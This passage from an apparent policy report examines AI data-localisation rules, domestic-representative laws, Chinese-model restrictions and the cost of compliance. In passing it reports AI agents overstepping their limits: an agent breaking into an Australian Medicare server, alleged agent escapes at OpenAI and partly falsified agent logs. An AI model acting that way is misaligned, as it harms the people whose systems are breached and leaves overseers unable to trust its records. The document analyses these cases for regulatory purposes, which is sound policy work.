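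The localisation measures that bind AI services mostly grew out of older concerns about privacy and national security. On 28 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Italy's data-protection authority, which enforces European privacy law, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. The authority gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025).

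DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The authority found that people who had already registered could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

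The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches by DeepSeek. The company had not appointed a representative in the EU, its privacy policy was only in English, and it did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. It also stored the data in China, which the authority treated as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR.

Article 32 requires companies to keep personal data secure but does not specify where they must store it. The order is weak evidence that storage in China is unsafe in itself, because it was an urgent decision made two days after the first questions and identifies no technical weakness in DeepSeek's servers. The finding about the representative is firmer because it depends on whether DeepSeek had appointed one in writing.

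The order also did not establish that AI companies must keep Europeans' data in Europe. The GDPR lets data leave under certain conditions, and Bronsky, Brisov and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, note that the regulation treats AI companies the same as others. They add that Ireland and Belgium also sent DeepSeek questions, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, and the Netherlands banned it from government devices.

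### South Korea's action against DeepSeek

The outcome in South Korea was milder. Its Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, and the company suspended new downloads on 15 February. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports that the app had sent users' device details and the text they typed to a cloud service owned by ByteDance. The Commission considered the transfer of typed text unnecessary.

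DeepSeek sent user data to companies in the United States as well as China, according to The Express Tribune. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) quotes an official at the Commission, who pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad and said DeepSeek's fault was that it had not informed users or obtained their permission. South Korea was therefore enforcing conditions on transfers, and DeepSeek could continue once it met them.

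In April the Commission told the company to establish a legal basis for the transfers, destroy the typed text it had already sent to ByteDance's service, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It also recommended appointing a domestic representative. The Asia Business Daily reported that the app was available again by 28 April, although officials had not yet confirmed that DeepSeek had destroyed the text.

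One weakness of rules about transfers is that a regulator can see that an app has stopped sending data, but must rely largely on the company or a foreign regulator to learn whether an overseas copy still exists. South Korean officials also have a harsher remedy. They required the deletion of a model in a case against the payment company Kakao Pay because of an illegal transfer to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. A developer that builds a model on badly handled data could therefore lose the model as well as pay a fine.

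### South Korea's domestic representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and Article 36 requires larger foreign companies to give the government someone inside the country to deal with. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, gives these thresholds, any one of which is enough:

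- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company also needs a representative if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct a service. The representative may be a company or law firm based in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's account of the draft decree. The foreign company is responsible if the representative breaks the law while doing the job.

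*국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column, lists three tasks for the domestic representative, and reporting incidents to the government is not among them. The representative submits the results of the safety measures that developers of the most advanced models must take, asks the government whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety measures for such systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

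The penalty for ignoring the rule is tiny. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000. According to the column, the decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a domestic representative at 20 million won, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the 1 trillion won threshold. The ministry is also generally not imposing fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as a death.

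By 7 August, Anthropic was the only foreign developer to have both appointed and registered a representative. Google was correcting its application and OpenAI had not finished registering (이, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*). People in the industry suggested that the companies already had working contacts with the ministry and saw no urgency. Some may also have been waiting for a bill that would give priority to local subsidiaries and require a permanent contact.

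South Korea had already tightened a similar rule in its privacy law. Since October 2025, a foreign company with a subsidiary there has had to appoint that subsidiary as its representative. Before the change, regulators found 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had subsidiaries but appointed law firms or separate companies instead. A subsidiary is usually more useful to an investigator, because its employees know the business and a court can reach its assets. But the subsidiary may not control the service. The science ministry says the AI rule can apply to a company with a Korean subsidiary if its foreign headquarters runs the service.

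A third rule, in consumer law, takes effect on 21 January 2027. It requires large foreign platforms to appoint a representative whom customers and Korea's Fair Trade Commission can contact. The Commission has already discussed the rule with OpenAI, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have to appoint representatives under three laws, although one subsidiary could presumably fill all three roles.

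ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to the AI Basic Act's thresholds, which are based on company size. The American think tank would require a provider, foreign or domestic, to have a representative only when officials designate its system as high-impact. Under the size thresholds, a small foreign company could sell a dangerous product without having a representative. But ITIF's alternative would probably miss an internal research agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, since nobody was selling it for a high-impact use. The size thresholds would at least give officials a contact in that case.

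### China's rules on exporting data

China has stricter rules, and they predate AI agents. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China. The legislature's reasons for the law included national security and China's sovereignty over its part of the internet. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the local storage requirement to companies that handle large amounts of personal information.

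Companies can still export data from China, subject to rules its internet regulator issued in March 2024. Under the main thresholds, a company needs a government security assessment to export the personal information of more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000. For smaller amounts, it can usually use a standard contract or obtain a certificate instead. It needs none of these to export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people.

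The lower threshold matters most for an agent that reads people's accounts, because Chinese law counts financial accounts, health information and a person's movements as sensitive. A service with more than 10,000 such users could need an assessment if it processed their data abroad. The rules exempt transfers necessary for a contract with the user, such as booking a foreign hotel, but the exemption probably would not cover a developer that sends the user's whole inbox abroad because its chips are there.

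The same privacy law bars companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so local storage can help investigators in one country while hindering those in another. If an agent running in China broke into an Australian server, Australian officials might wait longer for its logs than they waited for OpenAI's.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

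The proposal to exclude foreign models comes from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives. They published a report on 20 November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April, before the summer's break-ins, and that month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen, which Airbnb had publicly called "fast and cheap".

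The chairs want to avoid repeating the country's experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. Congress received a warning about the companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that AI models would be harder to remove because people can download, adapt and rename them, and build them into other products.

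The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would also have an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a milder proposal, a bill that advanced in Congress in September and would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

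The argument about dependence is fairly strong. According to the report, Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models, much as Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's in June. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, but might not get the next version. A bill of materials would show the company which products contain the model, so that it could replace it. This would be useful even if Congress never excluded anything.

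The security argument for excluding Chinese models from American contracts is more mixed. A model could have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss, which is a good reason for caution in a power station. But the report also cites the autumn attacks on South Korean banks, and the exclusion would do little to stop attackers. Those attacks affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool with two Chinese models, but also xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude Code. A person or group used agents to carry out these attacks, so they differ from the cases in which agents went beyond their instructions.

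### Would localisation have helped in the Medicare case?

One of several security claims made by supporters of localisation is that data are safer from intruders if they stay in the country. In the Medicare breach, the server's location made no difference because OpenAI's agent came in over the internet. Services Australia could have kept it out by fixing the vulnerability or taking the service offline. Blocking foreign internet addresses might have stopped a simple attempt, but other agents in 2026 sent requests through outside services, which would have hidden where the requests came from.

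Officials need access to a model's activity to supervise it, even if it runs in their country, though better supervision is another argument made for localisation. If OpenAI had run the agent in a Sydney data centre, its staff could still have missed the breach for weeks. An Australian inspector would have needed access to the agent's activity as well as the building.

Local logs might have helped once someone knew about the breach. Storing a copy of the agent's instructions and reasoning in Australia would have let officials check OpenAI's account of the breach sooner, if the law gave them access.

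However, an ordinary storage law would not have produced that copy. Such laws usually cover data that a company collects from people in the country, and this agent was doing internal research with no Australian customer. It would be simpler to require developers to preserve all their agents' logs, wherever they are, and to hand over the relevant ones quickly. A new law could instead require a local copy of any run that touches an Australian system, but that would be harder to follow because a developer may not know at the time that a run matters, as OpenAI did not in this case.

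A local representative would probably have known whom to call in Canberra, which could have avoided the delay after OpenAI emailed a public inbox. The government could also have served formal demands on the representative. But it had no reason to demand anything before the email arrived, so it would not have learned of the incident sooner unless the representative had a duty to report incidents.

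Supporters also want to keep data away from foreign governments. The Medicare breach does not show whether local storage does this, since no government ordered the agent to do anything. Local storage can help only partly, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when they store it abroad. If an Australian agency stored its data with an American cloud provider in Sydney, American authorities could still demand it.

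Localisation can also weaken security. Companies in electronic payments, cloud computing and air travel told the OECD that it could increase their exposure to fraud and cyberattacks and make them less resilient to shocks. This is plausible, because a payment company that cannot compare records across borders may not notice that someone is using the same stolen card in two countries, and every additional data centre needs its own defences.

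### What localisation costs

The best-known estimates come from the OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*. Its economists combined a questionnaire for businesses, statistical analysis and a mathematical model of the world economy. They counted the benefits of trust as well as the costs of regulation, since people may buy more from abroad if the law protects their data. These are the model's results for the world as a whole:

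| Scenario | Change in GDP | Change in exports |
|---|---|---|
| Every economy fully restricts its data flows | −4.5% | −8.5% |
| Data rules fragment along geopolitical lines | a loss of more than 1% | – |
| Every economy removes its rules on data flows | a loss of nearly 1% | a loss of just over 2% |
| Every economy adopts open rules with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.6% |
| Governments remove the localisation measures that now exist | +0.18% | +0.26% |
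| Every economy requires local storage but lets data leave | a loss of less than 0.1% | – |
| Every economy requires local storage and bans exports of data in finance, telecoms and information technology services | −0.5% | a loss of nearly 1% |

The 4.5 per cent loss, which critics of localisation are most likely to quote, applies to a world in which no data cross any border. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, that would be about $5 trillion. Requiring local storage while letting data leave would lose less than 0.1 per cent, or less than $110 billion. A rule that developers must keep a copy of their agents' logs in the country would be much closer to the second case.

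In the model, GDP would also fall if every economy removed its rules on data flows, because trade would become cheaper but people would trust it less. High-income economies would lose more than 2 per cent of GDP. Poorer countries would gain the most from the open approach with safeguards, which would raise GDP by over 4 per cent in low- and lower-middle-income economies.

All these figures are projections for whole economies and every kind of data, not measurements of what has happened to any AI company. A single country's rule for agents would have a far smaller effect than a rule that every government adopted at once.

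One small observed effect is that South Koreans could not newly download DeepSeek's app for about ten weeks, from 15 February to late April 2025. DeepSeek suspended the downloads itself, so the delay reflects both the rule on transfers and the time the company took to fix its privacy practices. Some developers have also released products later in Europe because of data-protection law. Companies also told the OECD, from experience, that their operating costs were higher, though companies that dislike a rule have some reason to exaggerate its costs.

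An individual developer's cost of running a model within each country depends largely on how much computing capacity it can share between countries. Suppose a company serves two countries, each of which needs 1,000 servers at its busiest hour and 400 when the other is busiest. The company needs 1,400 servers if the countries can share them, but 2,000, or 43 per cent more, if each country must process its own data. This duplication is a real problem with expensive AI chips, and it is worst for small countries whose demand would leave a local data centre idle for much of the day.

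A legal representative costs much less. The consultancy TIMEWELL says a GDPR representative usually charges €500 to €2,000 a year, and it expects similar fees in South Korea. This is a rough guess from a company that advises businesses on the rule, and a frontier developer should expect to pay more for someone who can check its safety documents. OpenAI could easily afford ten or twenty times that price, so cost is unlikely to explain why it had not registered a representative by August.

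## What reporting and audit duties cost

The fee for a local representative is a small part of what a developer spends on regulation. Reporting and audit duties also require staff, records and outside professionals. Most of the cost figures that supporters and opponents of the new laws cite are forecasts, and few of those forecasts concern frontier developers.

### What counts as a compliance cost

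Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. Anthropic's search of some 481 million transcripts may have been expensive, but it was voluntary, so the expense was not a compliance cost. A law requiring such searches would add little to Anthropic's costs and much more to those of a rival that had never done one.

The cost is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the law. Companies that dislike a rule have a reason to count all their safety spending as part of its cost, while supporters have a reason to count very little of it. A coalition that included one of SB 53's sponsors called the bill's duties on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to an analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

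Requiring model reports plausibly adds little cost, since the leading companies already published system cards. The added cost may grow over time, because a company can drop a voluntary practice in a bad year but has to keep performing a legal duty. The law's cost then includes the money the company would have saved by stopping.

Compliance cost has four main parts:

- fixed costs, such as writing a safety framework, employing compliance staff, monitoring agents and storing logs;
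- the cost of each incident, including the investigation, the legal decision on whether to report it, and the report itself;
- audit fees, along with the time employees spend answering the auditor's questions;
- the extra work of satisfying several authorities that regulate the same thing.

Fines and damages are separate, and so are sales lost because a rule delays a release.

### Forecasts for frontier developers

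The most direct official forecast of reporting costs comes from a proposed US rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting under President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. A company would have had to notify the Bureau if it planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security, model weights and safety test results.

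In its Federal Register notice (2024), the Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or $50,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour, while with five, each would spend 1,000 hours, or $150,000.

Trade groups including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that the $50,000 figure was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested that a company might spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, or 11 to 16 times as much. However, Pundi X probably did not have to file any reports itself.

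Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. They answered 280, 380 and 1,140. Rinehart offers these estimates as a gut check. They are weak evidence because the chatbots had no company's records to work from and the highest estimate was about four times the lowest.

Official estimates are not very reliable either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. It found errors in both directions, with one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

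The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state. The state's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight employees and outside consultants. But the committee was analysing a draft that required audits and required incident reports to go to the Attorney General. Legislators later removed the audit requirement and redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Senate's September analysis still used the old figures. Neither analysis includes an estimate of the cost to developers. Official estimates for the New York and Illinois laws are hard to find.

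METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides a rare record of resources actually used. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, the three investigators' six days at OpenAI would have cost $21,600. Their free access to OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000, more than 18 times as much. The comparison leaves out the investigators' work elsewhere and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers who helped them. Even so, it suggests computing could be a large part of the cost of investigating an incident involving hundreds of agents.

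### What an audit costs

The cost of an audit depends largely on how thoroughly the auditor investigates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which advocates outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors assess a developer's practices against standards and verify its safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. That would take far more expert time than reading a published framework, and more of the developer's time. A legislature could therefore make audits considerably more expensive by changing what auditors have to check.

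The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so it should cost less than testing a developer's models from scratch. A developer with a long, specific framework will probably pay more than one with a short, vague one, which would unfortunately encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A developer that becomes large enough to qualify later will have 90 days before the duty applies, according to Morrison Foerster.

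CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports two objections that legislators heard in May. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that the bill would let a next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could be an auditor, but TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. If a requirement's meaning is open to dispute, the company will pay for lawyers as well as auditors. A clear test, such as whether an agent's machine can reach the internet, should be cheaper to audit.

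The price also depends on what the developer gives the auditor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. They then measured its accuracy on three tasks:

- In estimating how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, more queries and computing helped more than seeing inside the model.
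- In detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one, access to the inside was decisive.
- In detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from seeing just one layer of the calculations behind the answer.

A developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret could therefore sometimes offer an auditor more queries and computing instead. This trade would serve the auditor poorly if it was trying to find out whether the developer had tampered with the evidence. The experiment was a simulation and did not put a dollar value on any of these resources, but it gives regulators a reason to negotiate over access to internals, queries and computing together.

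### Estimates for broader rules

Officials have made more detailed estimates for privacy and cybersecurity rules, which apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. California commissioned one for draft rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. After asking people in industry how long a risk assessment would take, the economists settled on 120 hours at an average hourly wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, which would cost $21,874 to $32,810.

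The cost estimate averages three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to do this work, because the actual number was unknown. The estimated first-year total for the package was about $3.4 billion. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion of this, nearly ten times as much as the risk assessments. California narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025, so the total applies to an earlier draft.

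Rinehart objects that small businesses will have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, which would bring the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760. This is a fair criticism of an estimate that assumes every business can do the work itself, but a firm with suitable staff would not pay the higher price.

The US estimate for cyber-incident reporting is much lower per firm. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and water to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimates that this will cost industry $1.4 billion, with 316,244 organisations affected and 210,525 reports, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*. Utility Dive reports that the estimate covers 11 years.

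That averages about $400 a year for each organisation. CISA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) separates the cost of reporting from the cost of preserving records and reading the rule. Many organisations would have to read the rule but would never file a report. The federal government expected to spend another $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 for each report it received, so a reporting duty can cost the authority almost as much as it costs industry.

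CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still listed as pending on 10 November. The final text is not public, as *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted in October. CISA may have changed who has to report, which would change the cost.

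The most quoted cost figures for the EU AI Act are misleading. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could make up as much as 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some systems. Both figures come from a dispute that began in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 per cent, to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, affiliated with the think tank ITIF, used figures from a study the Commission had commissioned to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that its estimate of a 17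 per cent increase in costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only if the company had none of the required measures in place already.

None of those figures covers frontier developers' duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, because the 2021 proposal did not include that duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws and said this would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total covers data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as AI, so it does not show the savings from changes to AI rules alone. It is also calculated from forecast costs, which makes it at least as uncertain as those forecasts.

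| Rule | Population | Method | Official estimate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting on frontier models, 2024 proposal | 0 to 15 companies | Hours to complete the survey | 5,000 hours a year | 333 hours a year each, if there are 15 |
| SB 53, August 2025 draft | Large frontier developers | State staff and consultants | $2 million a year for the state's Justice Department | No estimate for developers |
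| California privacy rules, early draft | Up to 52,326 businesses | Hours, wages and the share of firms affected | $3.4 billion in the first year | About $65,000 per business in the first year |
| CIRCIA, 2024 proposal | 316,244 organisations | Familiarisation, reporting and record-keeping | $1.4 billion for industry over 11 years | About $400 a year per organisation |
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Providers of high-risk systems | Cost of an average system | €6,000 to €7,000, before verification | The same, per system |

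None of these averages applies directly to a company like OpenAI, because a developer with tens of thousands of agents and partly falsified logs has a much harder job than a water company reporting a stolen password.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer has four reportable incidents in a year, and its employees spend 200 hours on each at $150 an hour. It also pays $1 million for an audit and $500,000 to maintain its framework, records and monitoring.

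| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 × 200 hours × $150 | $120,000 |
| Audit | One audit | $1,000,000 |
| Upkeep | Framework, records and monitoring | $500,000 |
| Total | | $1,620,000 |

The total is 0.324 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and 0.00324 per cent for one with $50 billion. For a company with $10 million, it would be 16.2 per cent, which could easily exceed its profit.

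About 93 per cent of the total cost does not depend on the number of incidents. It would take 50 incidents for handling them to cost as much as the audit and upkeep. At the example's rate, handling the 80 or so escapes that California alleges at OpenAI would cost $2.4 million. The largest developers could therefore afford to comply with a broader definition of an incident, even if each report took considerable work.

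The $500,000 estimate for upkeep is probably the least certain number. At $150 an hour, it would pay for fewer than two full-time employees and leave nothing for storing logs. If upkeep cost $5 million instead, the total would be $6.12 million. That is 1.2 per cent of revenue for the $500 million company, a noticeable expense, but only about 0.012 per cent for the $50 billion company.

### Revenue thresholds and smaller firms

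The three state laws limit this burden by requiring only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and, in Illinois, audits. In the example, a smaller developer would avoid most of the $1.5 million in fixed costs and pay $30,000 per incident, which is 0.3 per cent of revenue for the company with $10 million in revenue.

A company's costs jump when it crosses a revenue threshold. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would take on up to $1.5 million in new costs, about 0.3 per cent of its revenue. That seems too small to make a company stop growing.

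The computing-power threshold already excludes most small firms. In 2024 the Commerce Department described every company above its proposed thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. The senator who wrote SB 53 said the companies it covers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. Even for a developer that spent $100 million on training in a year, the example's compliance cost would add 1.6 per cent to that spending.

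The revenue threshold therefore mainly helps unusual companies that have raised enough money to train a frontier model but have few customers. Such a company could afford an audit, and its models might be as dangerous as those of a larger rival. Legislators could close this gap by also counting what a company spends on computing. They would have to avoid including universities or charities that receive free computing time but have little money for auditors.

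The number of firms a law covers can matter more than the cost to each one. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. That is less per year than in the example for a frontier developer. The estimate is as weak as Rinehart's chatbot experiment, but the paper's criticism of the bill's scope is stronger. The bill's definitions were so broad that the State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. By contrast, if six large developers each spent $1.62 million a year on frontier AI rules, the total would be less than $10 million a year.

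High costs can also make a law less effective. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that expensive duties and high fines together give companies a reason to avoid as many of the EU AI Act's requirements as they can while obeying its letter. In Illinois, the $1 million audit in the example would cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. A company thinking only about money might skip the audit and risk the fine, although the loss of trust from a public lawsuit over the missing audit would probably hurt it more.

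### When duties pass down to businesses that use agents

A developer can pass its duties on to the businesses that use its agents. Its contract might require a customer to keep logs, report unusual behaviour within a day and let the developer's auditor inspect the customer's records. Airia, a software vendor, expects SB 315 to affect other businesses through such contracts and through procurement. It gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the prediction, but the mechanism is realistic because a developer often cannot see what an agent does inside a customer's systems.

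Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a developer has 10,000 business customers and each spends 20 hours a year on these terms. At $150 an hour, that would cost each customer $3,000 and all of them $30 million, more than 18 times the developer's own compliance cost of $1.62 million. If the developer instead added its whole compliance cost to its prices, each customer would pay $162 more. Small firms would therefore be much better off with slightly higher prices than with demanding contracts, but they have little power to negotiate.

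Not all of the $30 million would be a compliance cost, because a business that lets an agent handle payments should be logging the agent's actions anyway for its own security. Much of the rest is avoidable if the developer builds logging into the product and asks customers only about events that affect someone else. Regulators could help by publishing standard contract terms, so a small business with agents from three developers does not have to follow three different procedures.

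No customer was running the agents involved in the 2026 break-ins, so those incidents give developers little reason to demand more from customers. A law aimed at them could put the duty on developers and bar them from passing the cost to customers through contract terms unrelated to the customers' own use of agents.

### Overlapping rules and a single report

Lawyers differ on how uniform the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory template. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, goes further, saying the states have effectively created a national standard. The firm also notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

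Published documents involve little duplicate work because California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can write one framework, detailed enough for New York, and publish it once. The second state then adds some legal checking but not a second safety programme. Illinois' audit is an additional cost, and CNHI reports that one objection to it was that it broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework at first.

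Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators have a rulemaking power that California's lack, so the two laws could also diverge. If its regulators start requiring logs or a root cause analysis, a report written for California will no longer be enough in New York.

Incident reports overlap more than frameworks do, but filling in the extra forms costs little. If the first report takes 20 hours to write and each of three further authorities takes five more, the extra 15 hours would cost $2,250, a small fraction of the $30,000 that each incident costs in the example. Checking that reports written on different days don't contradict one another could take longer, as could deciding whether the event is reportable under each law, especially in Europe, where the scope of Article 55 is in dispute.

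American cybersecurity rules can require duplicate reports. In 2023, a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed requirements to report cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying in September that officials had given a lot of attention to fitting CIRCIA's final rules into existing requirements.

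CIRCIA would not replace the AI reports, because it applies to organisations that suffer an incident. If an agent broke into a power company, the company might have to report to CISA while the developer reported to California, New York and Illinois. A shared incident number would let officials match the two accounts easily, making them more useful.

One report could satisfy several authorities if they agreed on a common form. The developer would send it by the earliest deadline and add details later. The state laws already leave room for a single federal report, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that state, foreign and proposed federal rules share many core elements. The EU's simplification package proposed something similar for EU privacy and cybersecurity laws, with a single online entry point that would pass a company's report to the right authorities.

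The definitions would be harder to combine. A developer could send the common form whenever an event met the broadest definition, and mark which laws it thought applied. This would save legal work, but California might receive reports that its law does not require, and companies might worry that prosecutors or plaintiffs would treat the reports as admissions. Authorities could reduce that worry by agreeing that filing the form does not concede that any law applies, and by giving the report the same protection in every jurisdiction that receives it.

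## Whether regulation delays the release of models

Estimates of what reports and audits cost leave out what developers and their customers lose when a rule delays a model. The best evidence on such delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026. The paper found that about one release in nine reached the EU later than it reached the United States, or never reached the EU. It attributed most delays to data-protection law and found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any.

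### How GovAI counted delays

The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, from June 2018 to May 2026, and compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US. They grouped models that arrived later than in the US with models that never arrived, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case.

| | EU | UK |
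|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the model that ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for one web app | None |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both markets (11 per cent of 375 is about 41, and 7 per cent is about 26). They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready.

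Regulation explains most of the delays, but delays were uncommon. Each of the 375 models could have been delayed in either of two markets, and regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5 per cent of those 750 cases.

The 11 per cent figure can't be used to work out a typical delay, because it combines models that arrived late with models that never arrived. GovAI highlights the delay to Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the best model in the world when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but European developers lost little because they could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans.

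*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, proposes tracking four milestones for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when a particular group of users can run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, hosted access began at once but the weights followed 11 days later, a gap that a study recording only one date would miss.

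Delays became rarer over time. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU or the UK late. It offers two explanations. The companies had turned from research groups into businesses with proper legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators had clarified how data-protection law applied to language models. Both are plausible, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

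### Why data-protection law held models back

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and the text and images used to train a model usually contain a lot of it. For years it was unclear when a developer could lawfully train on public posts. In April 2025 Ireland's data-protection regulator announced an investigation involving EU users' public posts. The law firm Slaughter and May cited the investigation as an example of the barriers facing developers that want to launch in the EU.

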